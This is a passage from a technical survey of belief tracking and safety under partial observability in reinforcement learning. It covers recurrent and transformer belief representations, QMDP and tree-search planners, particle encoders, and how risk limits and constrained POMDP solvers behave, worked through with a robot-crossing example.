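*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows when a linear recurrent network can match the exact belief. The network updates its memory by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a term for the new observation. If the memory holds the logarithm of the belief, multiplying by a likelihood becomes addition, which the network can do. The prediction step is the obstacle because it adds probabilities before taking the logarithm. If the state changes without randomness, a linear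 memory can reproduce the belief exactly. If the changes include a small random part of size ε, another linear memory identifies the true state with a long-run error rate of order ε log(1/ε), the best rate any filter can achieve.

The probabilities from this second memory can still be far from the exact ones. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − δ of the old value and adds δ times the log-likelihood of the new reading. At the crossing, a long run of "clear" readings would bring the memory's probability of a blockage to 15%, whatever δ is, while the exact value is 1.1%. "Clear" is the most likely state under both figures. A policy network can learn to correct for the distorted scale, but a filter that compares the probability with a 5% limit would never let the robot go.

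### How closely learned memories match the belief

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst trained five types of recurrent network from reward alone. In one task, the first observation showed which way to turn at the end of a 50-step corridor. They estimated how many bits of information each network's memory carried about the exact belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits, and no network with fewer than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

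Good decisions don't require a memory that matches the belief, though. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compares a network trained only on reward with one whose memory was trained to predict observations and rewards. One of its tasks closely resembles the crossing. A tiger moves between two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives +10, and listening gives −1 and an unreliable clue to the tiger's location.

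The researchers trained mappings from memory to exact belief and from exact belief to memory, since each should be recoverable from the other if the two are equivalent. In the easier tasks, the prediction-trained and reward-trained networks both earned close to the best possible reward, but the prediction-trained network's memory matched the belief more closely. When the tiger moved and the clues were least reliable, only the prediction-trained network came close to the best reward. It also adapted better when networks trained on clues that were right 70% of the time were given clues that were right 80% of the time, scoring −15.9 on average, compared with −25.6 for the reward-trained network.

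Transformers can carry belief information too. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. A linear function of the network's internal activity recovered the beliefs, including a fractal pattern. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found belief information in off-the-shelf language models reading sequences from 40 such processes. A linear decoder, fitted on 1,000 positions and tested on 4,000 others, recovered more about the belief than the next-symbol probabilities provide, as theory predicted for each process.

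But successful decoding doesn't prove that a network learned to track the belief. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on four-state processes with readings at three levels of clarity. A linear decoder explained 92.5%, 84.9% and 77.7% of the variation in the exact belief. An untrained transformer of the same design did about as well, and a decoder given only the last four symbols matched or beat both, because the recent input already contained the information. A safety monitor that depends on such a decoder could work in ordinary tests but fail when the important reading is older.

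### What the training objective leaves out

Training for reward can remove information that a safety check needs. Lambrechts and colleagues added hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the memory gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the added ones. A memory could lose information about a hazard in the same way if the hazard appears in the filter's safety requirement but not in the reward. Even when the reward includes the hazard, a policy that proceeds at any risk below 5% does not need to distinguish 1.1% from 3.4%, but a filter with a 2% limit does.

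A network may also fail to learn a state that the reward does depend on. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained networks to steer small hidden machines towards a rewarded final state. The past inputs fully determined each machine's state, so the experiment tested memory rather than the handling of uncertainty. For 86 of the 103 machines in one class, where no input ever merges two states, the network failed to encode the state.

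Learning to predict observations helped only when the observations carried information about the state, not when they were pure noise. For a machine that counts in cycles of five, Allchin added a signal that showed the true state 10% of the time and was otherwise random. A decoder identified the state 38 percentage points more often than guessing the most common state would. Training the network to predict the signal raised this margin to 47 points.

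*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary that predicts future observations as well as the full history does. Such a summary can still merge physical states that look the same. For example, if the training data contain no hard braking, a camera-based model may not learn to distinguish worn brakes from good ones.

Rare hazards also have little effect on average prediction loss. Suppose that after three "clear" readings, a model of the crossing rounds the 1.5% risk down to zero. Its predicted chance of another "clear" reading rises from 80.6% to 81.5%, which adds only about 0.00025 nats (the usual unit of prediction loss) to an unavoidable loss of 0.49. Abdullah X stopped training once a model was within 0.02 nats of the best possible predictor, a tolerance about 80 times larger than the loss added by ignoring this hazard.

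Extra training targets can restore some of the missing information. *SkyNet* (2026) tested this on a game with hidden cards. A linear decoder recovered nothing useful about them from the ordinary latent state. With additional prediction tasks, the decoder explained 7.6% of the variation in the total of the player's own hidden cards and 16.8% for the opponent's, but this would still be far too little for a safety check. Lambrechts and colleagues propose training the memory directly to carry information about the belief when the exact belief or a particle approximation is available.

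### Learning a set that contains the state

A safety filter may need only a region that is certain to contain the true state. *Set-membership* methods compute one by assuming that the noise is *unknown but bounded*. The designer specifies the largest possible error but not how likely smaller errors are.

Suppose a vehicle is between 5 and 6 metres along the track. It drives 2 metres, with an error of at most 0.5, so it must now be between 6.5 and 8.5. A sensor with the same maximum error reads 7.6, which allows 7.1 to 8.1. The new set is the overlap of the two ranges, 7.1 to 8.1, which is entirely below a limit at 8.5 metres. If the sensor had read 9.4, there would be no overlap, which would mean that one of the filter's assumptions was wrong.

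*Set-membership Belief State-based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to produce such sets and a policy that acts on them. It proves that the sets always contain the true state when the noise is unknown but bounded, and tests the method on six simulated robot-safety tasks with added noise.

The assumption suits a sensor with a hard limit on its error. It doesn't help at the crossing, where the set, like the belief support, would always contain both states. Gaussian noise eventually exceeds any finite limit. A limit of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of readings, but there is a 93% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent readings exceeds it. A wider limit makes this rarer, but it also enlarges the set, so the safety filter has to block more actions.

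## Training a policy that acts on the belief

The controller still needs a rule for turning its belief, exact or approximate, into an action. The rule has to weigh an action's immediate reward against what the controller can do later with the next reading.

### The Bellman equation on beliefs

Let V(b) be the highest average reward that any policy can collect from belief b onwards. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the equation that V satisfies. In this report's notation it is

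V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(bₐₒ) ]

- Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, averaged over the belief.
- Pr(o | b, a) is the probability of reading o, the same number that normalises the Bayes update.
- bₐₒ is the belief after the controller takes action a and receives reading o.
- γ discounts everything after the current step, and the maximum picks the best action.

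At the crossing, with p the probability that the way is clear, going is worth 110p − 100 and ends the run. Waiting is worth −1 + V(0.10 + 0.85p), because it leads to one predictable belief. Looking also gives a reward of −1 but leads to one of two beliefs, depending on the reading.

Solving this equation numerically gives a policy in which the robot goes when the probability of a blockage is below about 4.2% and looks otherwise. From the 50:50 start, two "clear" readings in a row are enough, since they lower that probability to 3.4%. The average total reward is about −2.6. It is negative because every look carries a penalty, the robot sometimes goes when the crossing is blocked, and it has no option to give up.

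### What a reading is worth

Suppose the robot has a fixed number of steps left and commits to a plan with an action for every possible sequence of readings. The plan has one average payoff if the crossing is clear now and another if it is blocked. Its payoff under a belief is the weighted average of the two, which is a straight line in p. Each plan gives one such line, and the best payoff at each p is the highest line at that point. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex. With one action left, for example, the curve is the larger of 110p − 100 and −1, which is flat up to p = 0.90 and rises steeply after that.

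Convexity implies that, under a correct model, a free reading never lowers the expected reward. The beliefs that might follow the reading average out to the belief the robot would have without it, and the average value of a convex function over several points is never below its value at their average. The amount by which the reading raises the expected reward is the *value of information*.

A reading has value only if it can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot can take one more action after the next reading. From the 50:50 start, that reading leads to p = 0.86 or p = 0.16. Both are below 0.90, so the robot won't go in either case and the reading is worth nothing. From p = 0.86, the next reading leads to 0.97 or 0.47. The robot goes only in the first case, and the reading is worth 5.3.

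Without a time limit or sensor readings, the best plan is to wait seven times and then go, which earns −39.5 on average. Using the sensor raises the average to −2.6, a gain of about 37. A perfect view of the crossing would raise it to 5.

### Why exact solutions are rare

The straight lines also give a method for solving small problems. An algorithm called value iteration starts with a simple set of lines and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, producing a new set each time. These sets can grow very fast. With three actions and two possible readings, one line can become 3, then 27, then 2,187, then about 14 million. The algorithm can delete most of these lines because they are never the highest anywhere, but finding all the useful ones is intractable. Three exact methods failed to solve Hauskrecht's test problem, a maze with only 20 rooms, six actions and eight possible readings.

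Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty in general. Hauskrecht lists three results:

- With a finite number of steps, finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard. It is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and researchers know of no efficient method for such problems.
- With an unlimited number of discounted steps, the corresponding yes-or-no question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every POMDP.
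- No efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation for every POMDP either.

These are worst-case results, and the crossing shows that particular problems can be easy. For larger problems, engineers use approximations that usually work but may lack a useful guarantee.

### QMDP and its blind spot

The best-known shortcut, *QMDP*, first solves the problem as if the controller could see the state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The controller then averages these values over its belief and takes the action with the highest average. The calculation is fast because a fully observed problem with a modest number of states is easy to solve.

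With a perfect view, a clear crossing is worth 10. A blocked one is worth 0, because the robot waits ten steps on average, at a cost of 10, and then earns 10. The action values follow:

| Action | If clear | If blocked | Average over the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −100 | 110p − 100 |
| Wait | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5p |
| Look | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5p |

Looking and waiting carry the same penalty and lead to the same next states, so QMDP gives them identical values. It assumes that the state will be visible after the next action, so it gives the reading no value. If the penalty for looking is slightly larger, say 1.01 instead of 1, a QMDP controller always prefers waiting to looking. It goes only when p is above 0.985, and waiting never takes p above 2/3, so the robot waits forever. QMDP calculates a value of 4.25 at the start, but the robot's true reward falls by 1 at every step.

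Hauskrecht points out that QMDP doesn't always avoid information-gathering actions. If looking had a penalty of 0.99, the robot would look every time, but only because looking had the smaller penalty. It would also be too cautious, needing four "clear" readings in a row from the start, twice as many as the optimal policy.

Hauskrecht's *fast informed bound* is a modest fix. It chooses the best follow-up action for each combination of current state and next reading, as though the controller would learn the state one step late. At the crossing, this is enough to distinguish the two actions.

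| Method | Calculated value at the start | Look or wait? | Goes when danger is below | "Clear" readings needed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 4.25 | tie | 1.5% | four, if it breaks ties by looking |
| Fast informed bound | 2.2 | look | 2.8% | three |
| Optimal | −2.6 | look | 4.2% | two |

Both approximations overestimate the value of continuing because they assume the robot will know more than it actually will. A robot that uses either one therefore waits for more certainty than is worthwhile.

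### Searching a tree of beliefs

A controller can also plan from its current belief, without solving the problem for every belief. It builds a tree with a branch for each action and, below that, a branch for each possible reading. Each node has its own updated belief. The controller assigns approximate values to the nodes at the bottom of the tree, then works upwards, averaging over readings and taking the maximum over actions, as in the Bellman equation.

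The depth of the tree determines whether the planner can detect the value of looking. Suppose a planner at the crossing uses QMDP values at the bottom of its tree. From the 50:50 start, trees of depth one, two and three still give looking and waiting the same value. After three "clear" readings the probability of danger is 1.49%, and QMDP goes only when that probability is below 1.48%, so none of the simulated readings changes an action. At depth four, the value of looking is about 0.4 higher than that of waiting.

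The search tree grows exponentially with depth, however. With ten actions and ten possible readings at each step, a tree of depth four has 100 million nodes at the bottom. Planners therefore sample possible futures instead of listing them all. POMCP, a widely used planner of this type, draws a state from the particles, simulates actions and readings, and runs more simulations on the branches that look promising.

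### PF-MCTQ: learning, tracking and searching together

Most tree-search planners assume that somebody has supplied the model. Tan and Xu combine search with learning in an algorithm called PF-MCTQ, which works as follows:

1. At the start of each period, fit the transition and observation models to all the data so far, then freeze them. Each period is twice as long as the last.
2. Track the belief with a particle filter that uses the frozen model.
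3. For each available action, simulate N futures to depth d, choosing the later actions at random. Each node of the tree collects the simulated states that pass through it.
4. Value each node at the bottom with QMDP, choosing one action for all the states collected there, and work back up the tree.
5. Usually take the best action, but sometimes take a random one to gather data for the model.

Tan and Xu measure performance by *regret*, the gap in value between the optimal policy and the algorithm's policy, summed over all T steps. They prove a bound that splits regret into four parts, then measure each part on a small problem while removing the other sources of error. The problem is a version of the tiger task in which every action gives a reading that is right 85% of the time.

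| Source of error | What reduces it | Rate in the bound | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | more data | total grows as T^(3/4) | T^0.57 |
| Particle belief | more particles, J | J^(−1/(2κ)) per step | J^(−0.59) |
| Sampled futures | more simulations, N | N^(−1/2) per step | N^(−0.50) |
| QMDP values | deeper search, d | γᵈ per step, with γ = 0.8 | 0.80ᵈ |

Only the model error shrinks with experience alone. The other three errors are computational, and they add a fixed loss per step until the designer uses more computation. They also interact, since a deeper tree spreads the same number of simulations over more branches. For a fixed N, the bound first falls and then rises as d increases. The smallest settings that brought each of the three computational errors below 0.05 were 64 particles, 64 simulations and depth nine.

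The particle term shows how loose the bound can be. For this problem, the formula for κ gives about 19, so halving the guaranteed error would take more than 100 billion times as many particles. At the measured rate, halving the error takes about three times as many. An engineer can use the theorem to identify which errors exist and what reduces them, but not to choose the number of particles.

The QMDP error depends on Ξ, the most the controller can lose at any belief by choosing one action for all states instead of the best action for each. At depth d, the error in value is at most γ^(d+1)Ξ/(1 − γ). At the crossing, Ξ is only about 1.5, but γ is 1, so the bound is infinite and the controller can wait forever, losing a little at each step.

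The theorem requires strong assumptions. The next-state distributions must overlap, as the particle bound also requires, and every reading must be possible in every state. There must also be finitely many actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. These conditions let ordinary random exploration collect enough data, but many practical problems don't meet them. For example, if a sensor reveals exactly which of 32 boxes holds an item, eight particles all miss the right box 78% of the time.

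In another test by Tan and Xu, the controller must match whichever of two hidden contexts applies to earn a reward. A separate sensing action earns no reward but reveals the context with a given accuracy. With a search depth of zero or one, the controller never used the sensing action and scored 0.500 at every accuracy.

| Sensing accuracy | Depth 0 or 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
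| 65% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| 75% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| 85% | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.722 |

The search must go deeper when sensors are noisier, because the controller has to combine several readings before they change its action. But plain QMDP matched the optimal return in the tiger problem. Every action there gives an equally good reading, so QMDP loses no return by ignoring the value of information.

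Sampling error can cancel the benefit of searching deeper. On a version of the sensing task where the optimum was 7.45, a depth-two search scored 6.37 with 1,536 simulated steps per decision and 7.30 with 6,144. A depth-three search with 2,304 steps scored only 5.69. Sending more simulations to promising branches raised the depth-three score to 6.74, but the proof doesn't cover this method.

The experiments with neural networks and simulated walking robots all used a search depth of zero, so they test the particle filter and the learned model but not the belief search that would correct QMDP's failure to value gathering information.

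### Giving a particle belief to a neural network

Searching at every step may be too slow for a fast machine. The alternative is to train a policy network in advance to map a belief directly to an action. At the crossing, the network needs only one number as input, p. A particle belief is harder to use because it is a list of weighted states in no particular order, while an ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs in fixed positions.

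Gupta and colleagues tested which conversion works best. They kept the source of the belief and the training algorithm the same and changed only the encoder, the part that turns particles into a fixed-length vector. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The encoders fall into three families:

- **Summary statistics** give the network the mean and covariance (the "Gaussian" encoder) or a longer list of moments.
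- **Generating-function features** calculate log Σ wᵢ exp(t·xᵢ) for 64 values of t, where xᵢ and wᵢ are the particles and their weights. Another version uses the gradient of this function.
- **Set networks** process the particles with a learned network whose output doesn't depend on their order. Deep Sets adds up the results for individual particles, PointNet takes the maximum, and the Set Transformer also compares particles with one another.

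Some encoders learned from reward alone. Others were pretrained either to reconstruct the particles or to predict something relevant to the task, such as the target's position. The table gives success rates in percent, except for Beacon Sweep, where it gives the share of beacons reached. In the last two columns, the pretrained encoders stayed frozen while the policy learned.

| Task | Gaussian | Deep Sets | PointNet | Set Transformer | Set Transformer, reconstruction | Set Transformer, task prediction |
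|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not run | not run |
| Ant Tag | 55 | 85 | 69 | 87 | 79 | 87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 32 | 59 | 29 | 43 | 40 | 36 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 29 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
| Beacon Sweep | 22 | 97 | 98 | 21 | 87 | 100 |
| Faint Beacon | 13 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 88 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 13 | 15 | 30 | 11 | 13 | 91 |
| Odd–Even | 31 | 31 | 57 | 22 | 62 | 87 |

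**Information gathering.** In Car–Flag and the three Ant Tag tasks, the policy has to move to learn where its goal is. Set networks trained from reward did best overall, and pretraining rarely helped. In Hideout Ant Tag, the target hides in one of two dens, and two decoy dens end the run. The two possible layouts produce beliefs with the same mean and covariance, so the Gaussian encoder, which keeps only the mean and covariance, can't tell safe dens from decoys. The other encoders scored about 70% to 75%. The target is in the nearer den 74% of the time, so policies that identified the right layout and searched only the nearer den would score about the same.

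In the beacon tasks, the belief has five clusters, one for each survivor. Beacon Sweep requires a visit to all five, and several encoders trained only on reward nearly solved it. Faint Beacon requires a visit to the cluster with the fewest particles, and Diffuse Beacon to the one with the widest spread, so the policy must compare clusters. Choosing a cluster at random succeeds 20% of the time on these two tasks. The best encoders trained only on reward reached 21% on Faint Beacon and 30% on Diffuse Beacon. Pretraining the Set Transformer to predict the direction of the correct cluster raised its scores to 88% on Faint Beacon and 91% on Diffuse Beacon.

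**Fine detail.** In Odd–Even, the policy has to name a hidden integer from noisy readings that always have the same parity as the integer, so the belief rules out every second value. Task prediction brought all three set networks to 87%, compared with 88% for choosing the most probable integer.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that an encoding that reconstructs the belief well may not be a good input for control. The clearest case is Faint Beacon, where the Set Transformer reached only 13% after reconstruction pretraining, although the same pretraining had preserved enough of the clusters' positions for Beacon Sweep. An encoder can preserve the particles' positions in a form that makes the clusters' sizes hard for the policy to compare.

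But training a network to predict the hidden state can also hurt performance. On Lantern Ant Tag, pretraining Deep Sets to predict the target's position cut the success rate from 59% to 30%. Training a network to output one best position does little to preserve the uncertainty the robot needs to decide where to search.

These results cover eight tasks and one training algorithm, and each pretrained encoder came from a single pretraining run. Some of the prediction targets used the simulator's hidden state, which isn't available on a real machine. A safety filter can avoid the encoding problem by calculating risk directly from the particles.

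### Policies with memory and no explicit belief

The main alternative is a recurrent policy, which learns its own memory from observations and rewards. Tests of these policies are easy to misread. Some popular walking tasks hide either positions or velocities. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that recurrent policies without this information often beat memoryless policies that could see everything. The recurrent network was a better learner for reasons unrelated to the missing information, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that a policy's memory works well.

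The POBAX benchmark keeps only tasks where giving the policy more information about the state clearly improves its score. On these tasks, PPO with a recurrent network, a variant of it designed for partial observability, and PPO with a transformer all did better than policies that used only the current observation, but worse than policies with more information. In a 10 × 10 game of Battleship, the comparison policy calculated an optimal belief from the same hits and misses that the learned policies used, so the gap measures what they failed to extract from their own history. The benchmark omits a third maze because it was too hard for all three algorithms.

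Tan and Xu compared their method directly with recurrent policies on a simulated four-legged robot. Late in training, at 40,000 to 49,200 steps, the average returns were:

| Hidden quantity | PF-MCTQ | PPO with recurrent network | Recurrent soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 893 | 599 | −123 |
| Velocity | 822 | 669 | 593 |

The particle method had only three runs, while the others had five. With velocity hidden, its 95% interval of ±268 includes the averages of both other methods. Its first configuration had collapsed to −396 and −518 over the same period, which the researchers fixed mainly by updating the policy once every ten steps instead of every step. On another robot, the method performed poorly when position was hidden, possibly because errors in the learned model dominated. Recurrent PPO was also the fastest to train, taking 5.5 seconds per 1,000 steps compared with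 15.8 for PF-MCTQ.

Some designs combine the two approaches. In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026), a recurrent network maintains a mean and a covariance, so the policy receives a measure of confidence along with the remembered evidence. In a small pilot, this design nearly matched the best recurrent baseline overall and did slightly better under the hardest noise and under noise levels absent from training. Zhao and colleagues gave their hand-constructed linear memory to a policy as input in a small game, where it also worked well.

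An explicit belief is the better choice when engineers have a good model of the motion and sensors, when real experience is scarce, or when they expect to replace a sensor later. It also suits problems with rare hazards, because the model can supply probabilities for events that hardly appear in the training data. Recurrent memory is preferable when the observations are images that nobody can model well, when a fast simulator can supply millions of steps, or when the hidden part of the state, such as a velocity, can be inferred from a few recent observations. Tree search is worth the extra computation when the machine has time between actions and must weigh the value of information against the effort of gathering it.

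A recurrent policy can also run alongside an explicit belief that only the safety filter uses. Whichever policy the designer chooses, training on reward alone determines how much risk it takes. At the crossing, the optimal policy proposes going when the probability of danger is 3.4%, which a filter with a 2% limit would block.

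## Choosing the safety requirement and its risk limit

A risk limit means little until the designer defines what counts as a failure and over what period. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, give an example that includes both: go to A through B within 30 minutes, with less than a 0.001% probability of failure. If the vehicle's controller acts once a second, the limit allows an average failure probability of about 6 in a billion per action.

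### Four requirements

Let F be the set of unsafe combinations of state and action, such as going while the crossing is blocked. At step t, the system is in state sₜ and executes action aₜ. The belief is bₜ, and its support is Bₜ. Designers mostly use four requirements.

| Requirement | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero violation | (s, aₜ) ∉ F for every s in Bₜ, at every t | no risk at all, however small |
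| Per-moment limit | Σ bₜ(s) over all s with (s, aₜ) ∈ F is at most λ, at every t | small risks repeated without end |
| Mission limit | Pr((sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for some t ≤ T) ≤ Δ | a large risk at one moment, if the total stays low |
| Expected-cost limit | E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ĉ | a high cost in some runs, if others are cheap |

A filter can easily check a per-moment limit by adding up the probabilities of the unsafe states. Proving in advance that a system will always meet the limit is much harder. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* that checking this by solving the POMDP is undecidable. A mission limit depends on future actions, so to check it, a filter needs either a plan or a share of the allowed risk for each step.

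An expected-cost limit suits quantities that add up, such as energy use. It is also popular because costs then have the same mathematical form as rewards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how it relates to a mission limit. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, with no discounting, the expected cost equals the expected number of violations. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is no greater than that number, so a cost limit of 0.01 also keeps the mission risk at or below 1%.

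The reverse doesn't hold. If every violation lasts 30 steps, the same cost limit allows a violation in only one run in 3,000, which may be far stricter than intended. Discounting loosens the limit. With γ = 0.99, a one-step violation 200 steps from now adds only 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 would allow it in 7.5% of runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the two requirements as related but not equivalent.

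An average can also hide a dangerous state in the belief. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* therefore uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst part of the belief. If the crossing has a 3.4% chance of being blocked and a collision costs 100, the average cost of going is 3.4. The average over the worst 5% of the belief is 68.

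### How risk accumulates

The filter in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* gives a safety guarantee for each interval between two measurements. If the system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ in each interval, it stays safe over M intervals with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴹ. A 99% guarantee per interval therefore becomes a 60.5% guarantee over 50 intervals. To guarantee 99% over all 50, the risk limit δ per interval must be 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02%.

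The paper misprints this conversion as 1 − δ^(1/M), where δ is the allowed mission risk. An engineer who used that version would set a limit of 8.8% per interval, which guarantees only a 1% chance of a safe mission.

A stricter limit also needs more computation. The paper's statistical method, conformal prediction, needs at least (1 − δ)/δ particles for a limit of δ, which is 99 particles for a 1% limit and 4,975 for the limit of about 0.02%.

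The product formula requires each interval's guarantee to hold given that the earlier intervals were safe. Without that condition, Boole's inequality still limits the total risk, to at most 50% for 50 intervals with a 1% risk each. For small risks the two methods give nearly the same result, since dividing a total limit of 1% by 50 also gives 0.02% per interval. The paper also assumes that a new measurement never turns a belief that meets the limit into one that doesn't. No exception appeared in its tests, but a single "blocked" reading at the crossing can raise the danger from 1.1% to 26%.

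These bounds cover the worst case, and the true risk may be much lower. Suppose the only danger is a 1% chance that the robot's map is wrong. The risk is 1% in every interval, but it is the same risk each time, so the total over 50 intervals is still 1%. A filter with a 0.02% limit per interval would stop this robot even though it meets a 1% mission limit.

Dividing the risk equally can also be wasteful. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) sets one limit on the total collision probability and lets the planner distribute it unevenly. If only two of 50 intervals bring a vehicle near an obstacle, the planner could allow each of those two a 0.5% risk instead of 0.02%.

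### Risk limits at the crossing

The robot at the crossing takes only one risky action, so a limit on the risk at each moment also limits the risk of the whole run. The table shows the effect of different limits on a robot whose belief starts at 50:50 and who keeps looking until it may go. With the 5% limit, the robot follows the optimal policy, which is to go only when the probability of danger is below 4.2%.

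| Risk limit | "Clear" readings needed from the start | Runs in which it goes while blocked | Average number of looks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | two | 3.4% | 9 | −2.6 |
| 2% | three | 1.5% | 12 | −3.6 |
| 1.2% | four | 1.2% | 16 | −6.9 |
| 1% | it never goes | none | no end | falls by 1 per look |

Tightening the limit from 5% to 2% prevents more than half of the collisions and lowers reward by about one unit. Tightening it from 2% to 1.2% prevents far fewer collisions and lowers reward by more than three units. A 1% limit is below the lowest risk achievable with the sensor, about 1.1%, so the robot never crosses.

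A designer should compare a proposed limit with the lowest risk they can establish using the sensors. If the limit is lower than that risk, the designer has to change the sensor, the task or the limit. For example, a sensor that was right 95% of the time would make a 1% limit workable.

The same check applies to longer missions. If the robot has to make 50 separate crossings, a 1% risk limit for the whole mission allows about 0.02% per crossing. Even if the robot waited for the lowest possible risk every time, it would have about a 43% chance of starting at least one crossing while the way was blocked.

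A 2% mission limit on a single crossing is looser than a 2% per-moment limit. Before each run, the robot could require two "clear" readings with probability 27% and three otherwise. Its overall risk would be 2%, but in some runs it would go when the probability of danger under its belief was 3.4%, which a 2% per-moment limit never allows.

### When the model is wrong

All these percentages come from the model. A belief of 1.5% means that the crossing would be blocked in 1.5% of such cases if the transition and observation models were correct. Suppose rain lowers the sensor's accuracy from 85% to 75% and nobody updates the model. After three "clear" readings, the filter still calculates a risk of 1.5% and lets the robot cross, but the true risk is 4.9%. With this weaker sensor, no number of "clear" readings could bring the true risk below 2.5%, so a filter with the right model and a 2% limit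 would never allow the crossing.

A statistical guarantee computed from the belief has the same weakness. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* assumes that its particles are independent samples from the true belief. A finite particle filter meets this assumption only approximately, and a filter with a wrong model may not meet it at all. Engineers have to compare predicted risks with recorded outcomes to find out whether violations occur as often as predicted.

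### Building the limit into the planner

Designers can also enforce a requirement without a separate filter. The solution to a *constrained POMDP* is the policy with the highest reward among those that meet an expected-cost limit. A *chance-constrained POMDP* uses a mission limit instead.

Many solvers for constrained POMDPs turn the limit into a price. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier, and repeat three steps:

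1. Improve the policy for the current value of λ.
2. Estimate the policy's expected cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit, and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, use this method when the model is unknown. Their policy acts on a window of recent actions and observations instead of the full history. They prove the first bounds on lost reward and excess cost that hold after a finite number of rounds in such problems. The error from shortening the history is at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ)², where l is the window length and κ measures how quickly old information stops mattering. Lowering the planner's cost limit by this amount ensures that any policy that meets the lower limit also meets the original one.

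The bound can require very long windows. If κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.95, the error falls below 0.1 only at l = 13. The researchers' test, a 7 × 7 grid with four actions and five possible observations, has about 4 × 10¹⁷ possible windows of that length. The theorem also requires every action and reading to bring any two beliefs closer together. The crossing fails this condition because a "blocked" reading can move two beliefs further apart, although the researchers say a weaker condition over several steps would be enough. The guarantee covers the average of all the policies produced during training, so the final policy may still exceed the limit.

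For mission limits, an older solver, RAO*, searches forward through the beliefs the system could reach, estimating both reward and the probability of failure. It needs finite sets of states, actions and observations. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to larger problems by training a network to estimate the value of a belief, the best action and the probability of a future failure. A tree search then combines the current risk, p, with the estimated later risk, p′, as p + (1 − p)p′, and chooses among the actions whose combined risk is below a threshold.

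If the threshold is fixed, there may be no action whose estimated risk is within it. The search raises the threshold when estimated risks exceed it and lowers it when they don't, so at least one action is always available. With a 1% target, the system failed in 1% of runs on a localisation task and in none on an aircraft task, over 100 runs each. On a carbon-storage task with a 5% target, it failed in 5%. With a fixed threshold, the failure rates were 66%, 3% and 69% respectively.

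These results are encouraging, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% target. A system with a true failure rate of 3% would have at most one failure in 100 runs about 19% of the time. Because the threshold can move, the search can also choose an action whose failure risk is above the target, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the result may deviate from that target.

### A limit that holds only on average

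A planner can meet an expected-cost limit at the start and then knowingly exceed it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks costs 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

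If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of entering it rises to 8, but the optimal policy still enters. If the sensor had reported no rocks, the expected cost would have been 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is exactly 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour *stochastic self-destruction*. It comes from the requirement itself, so a better solver would not remove it.

They fix this by applying the limit again after every reading. The planner keeps a remaining budget, subtracts the expected cost of each action, and rejects any plan whose future expected cost exceeds what is left. The rover then has to avoid tunnel A after a report of rocks. In a simplified version of this problem, a standard solver broke the repeated limit in 51% of runs and earned an average reward of 12, while their solver, ARCS, never broke it and earned 10.

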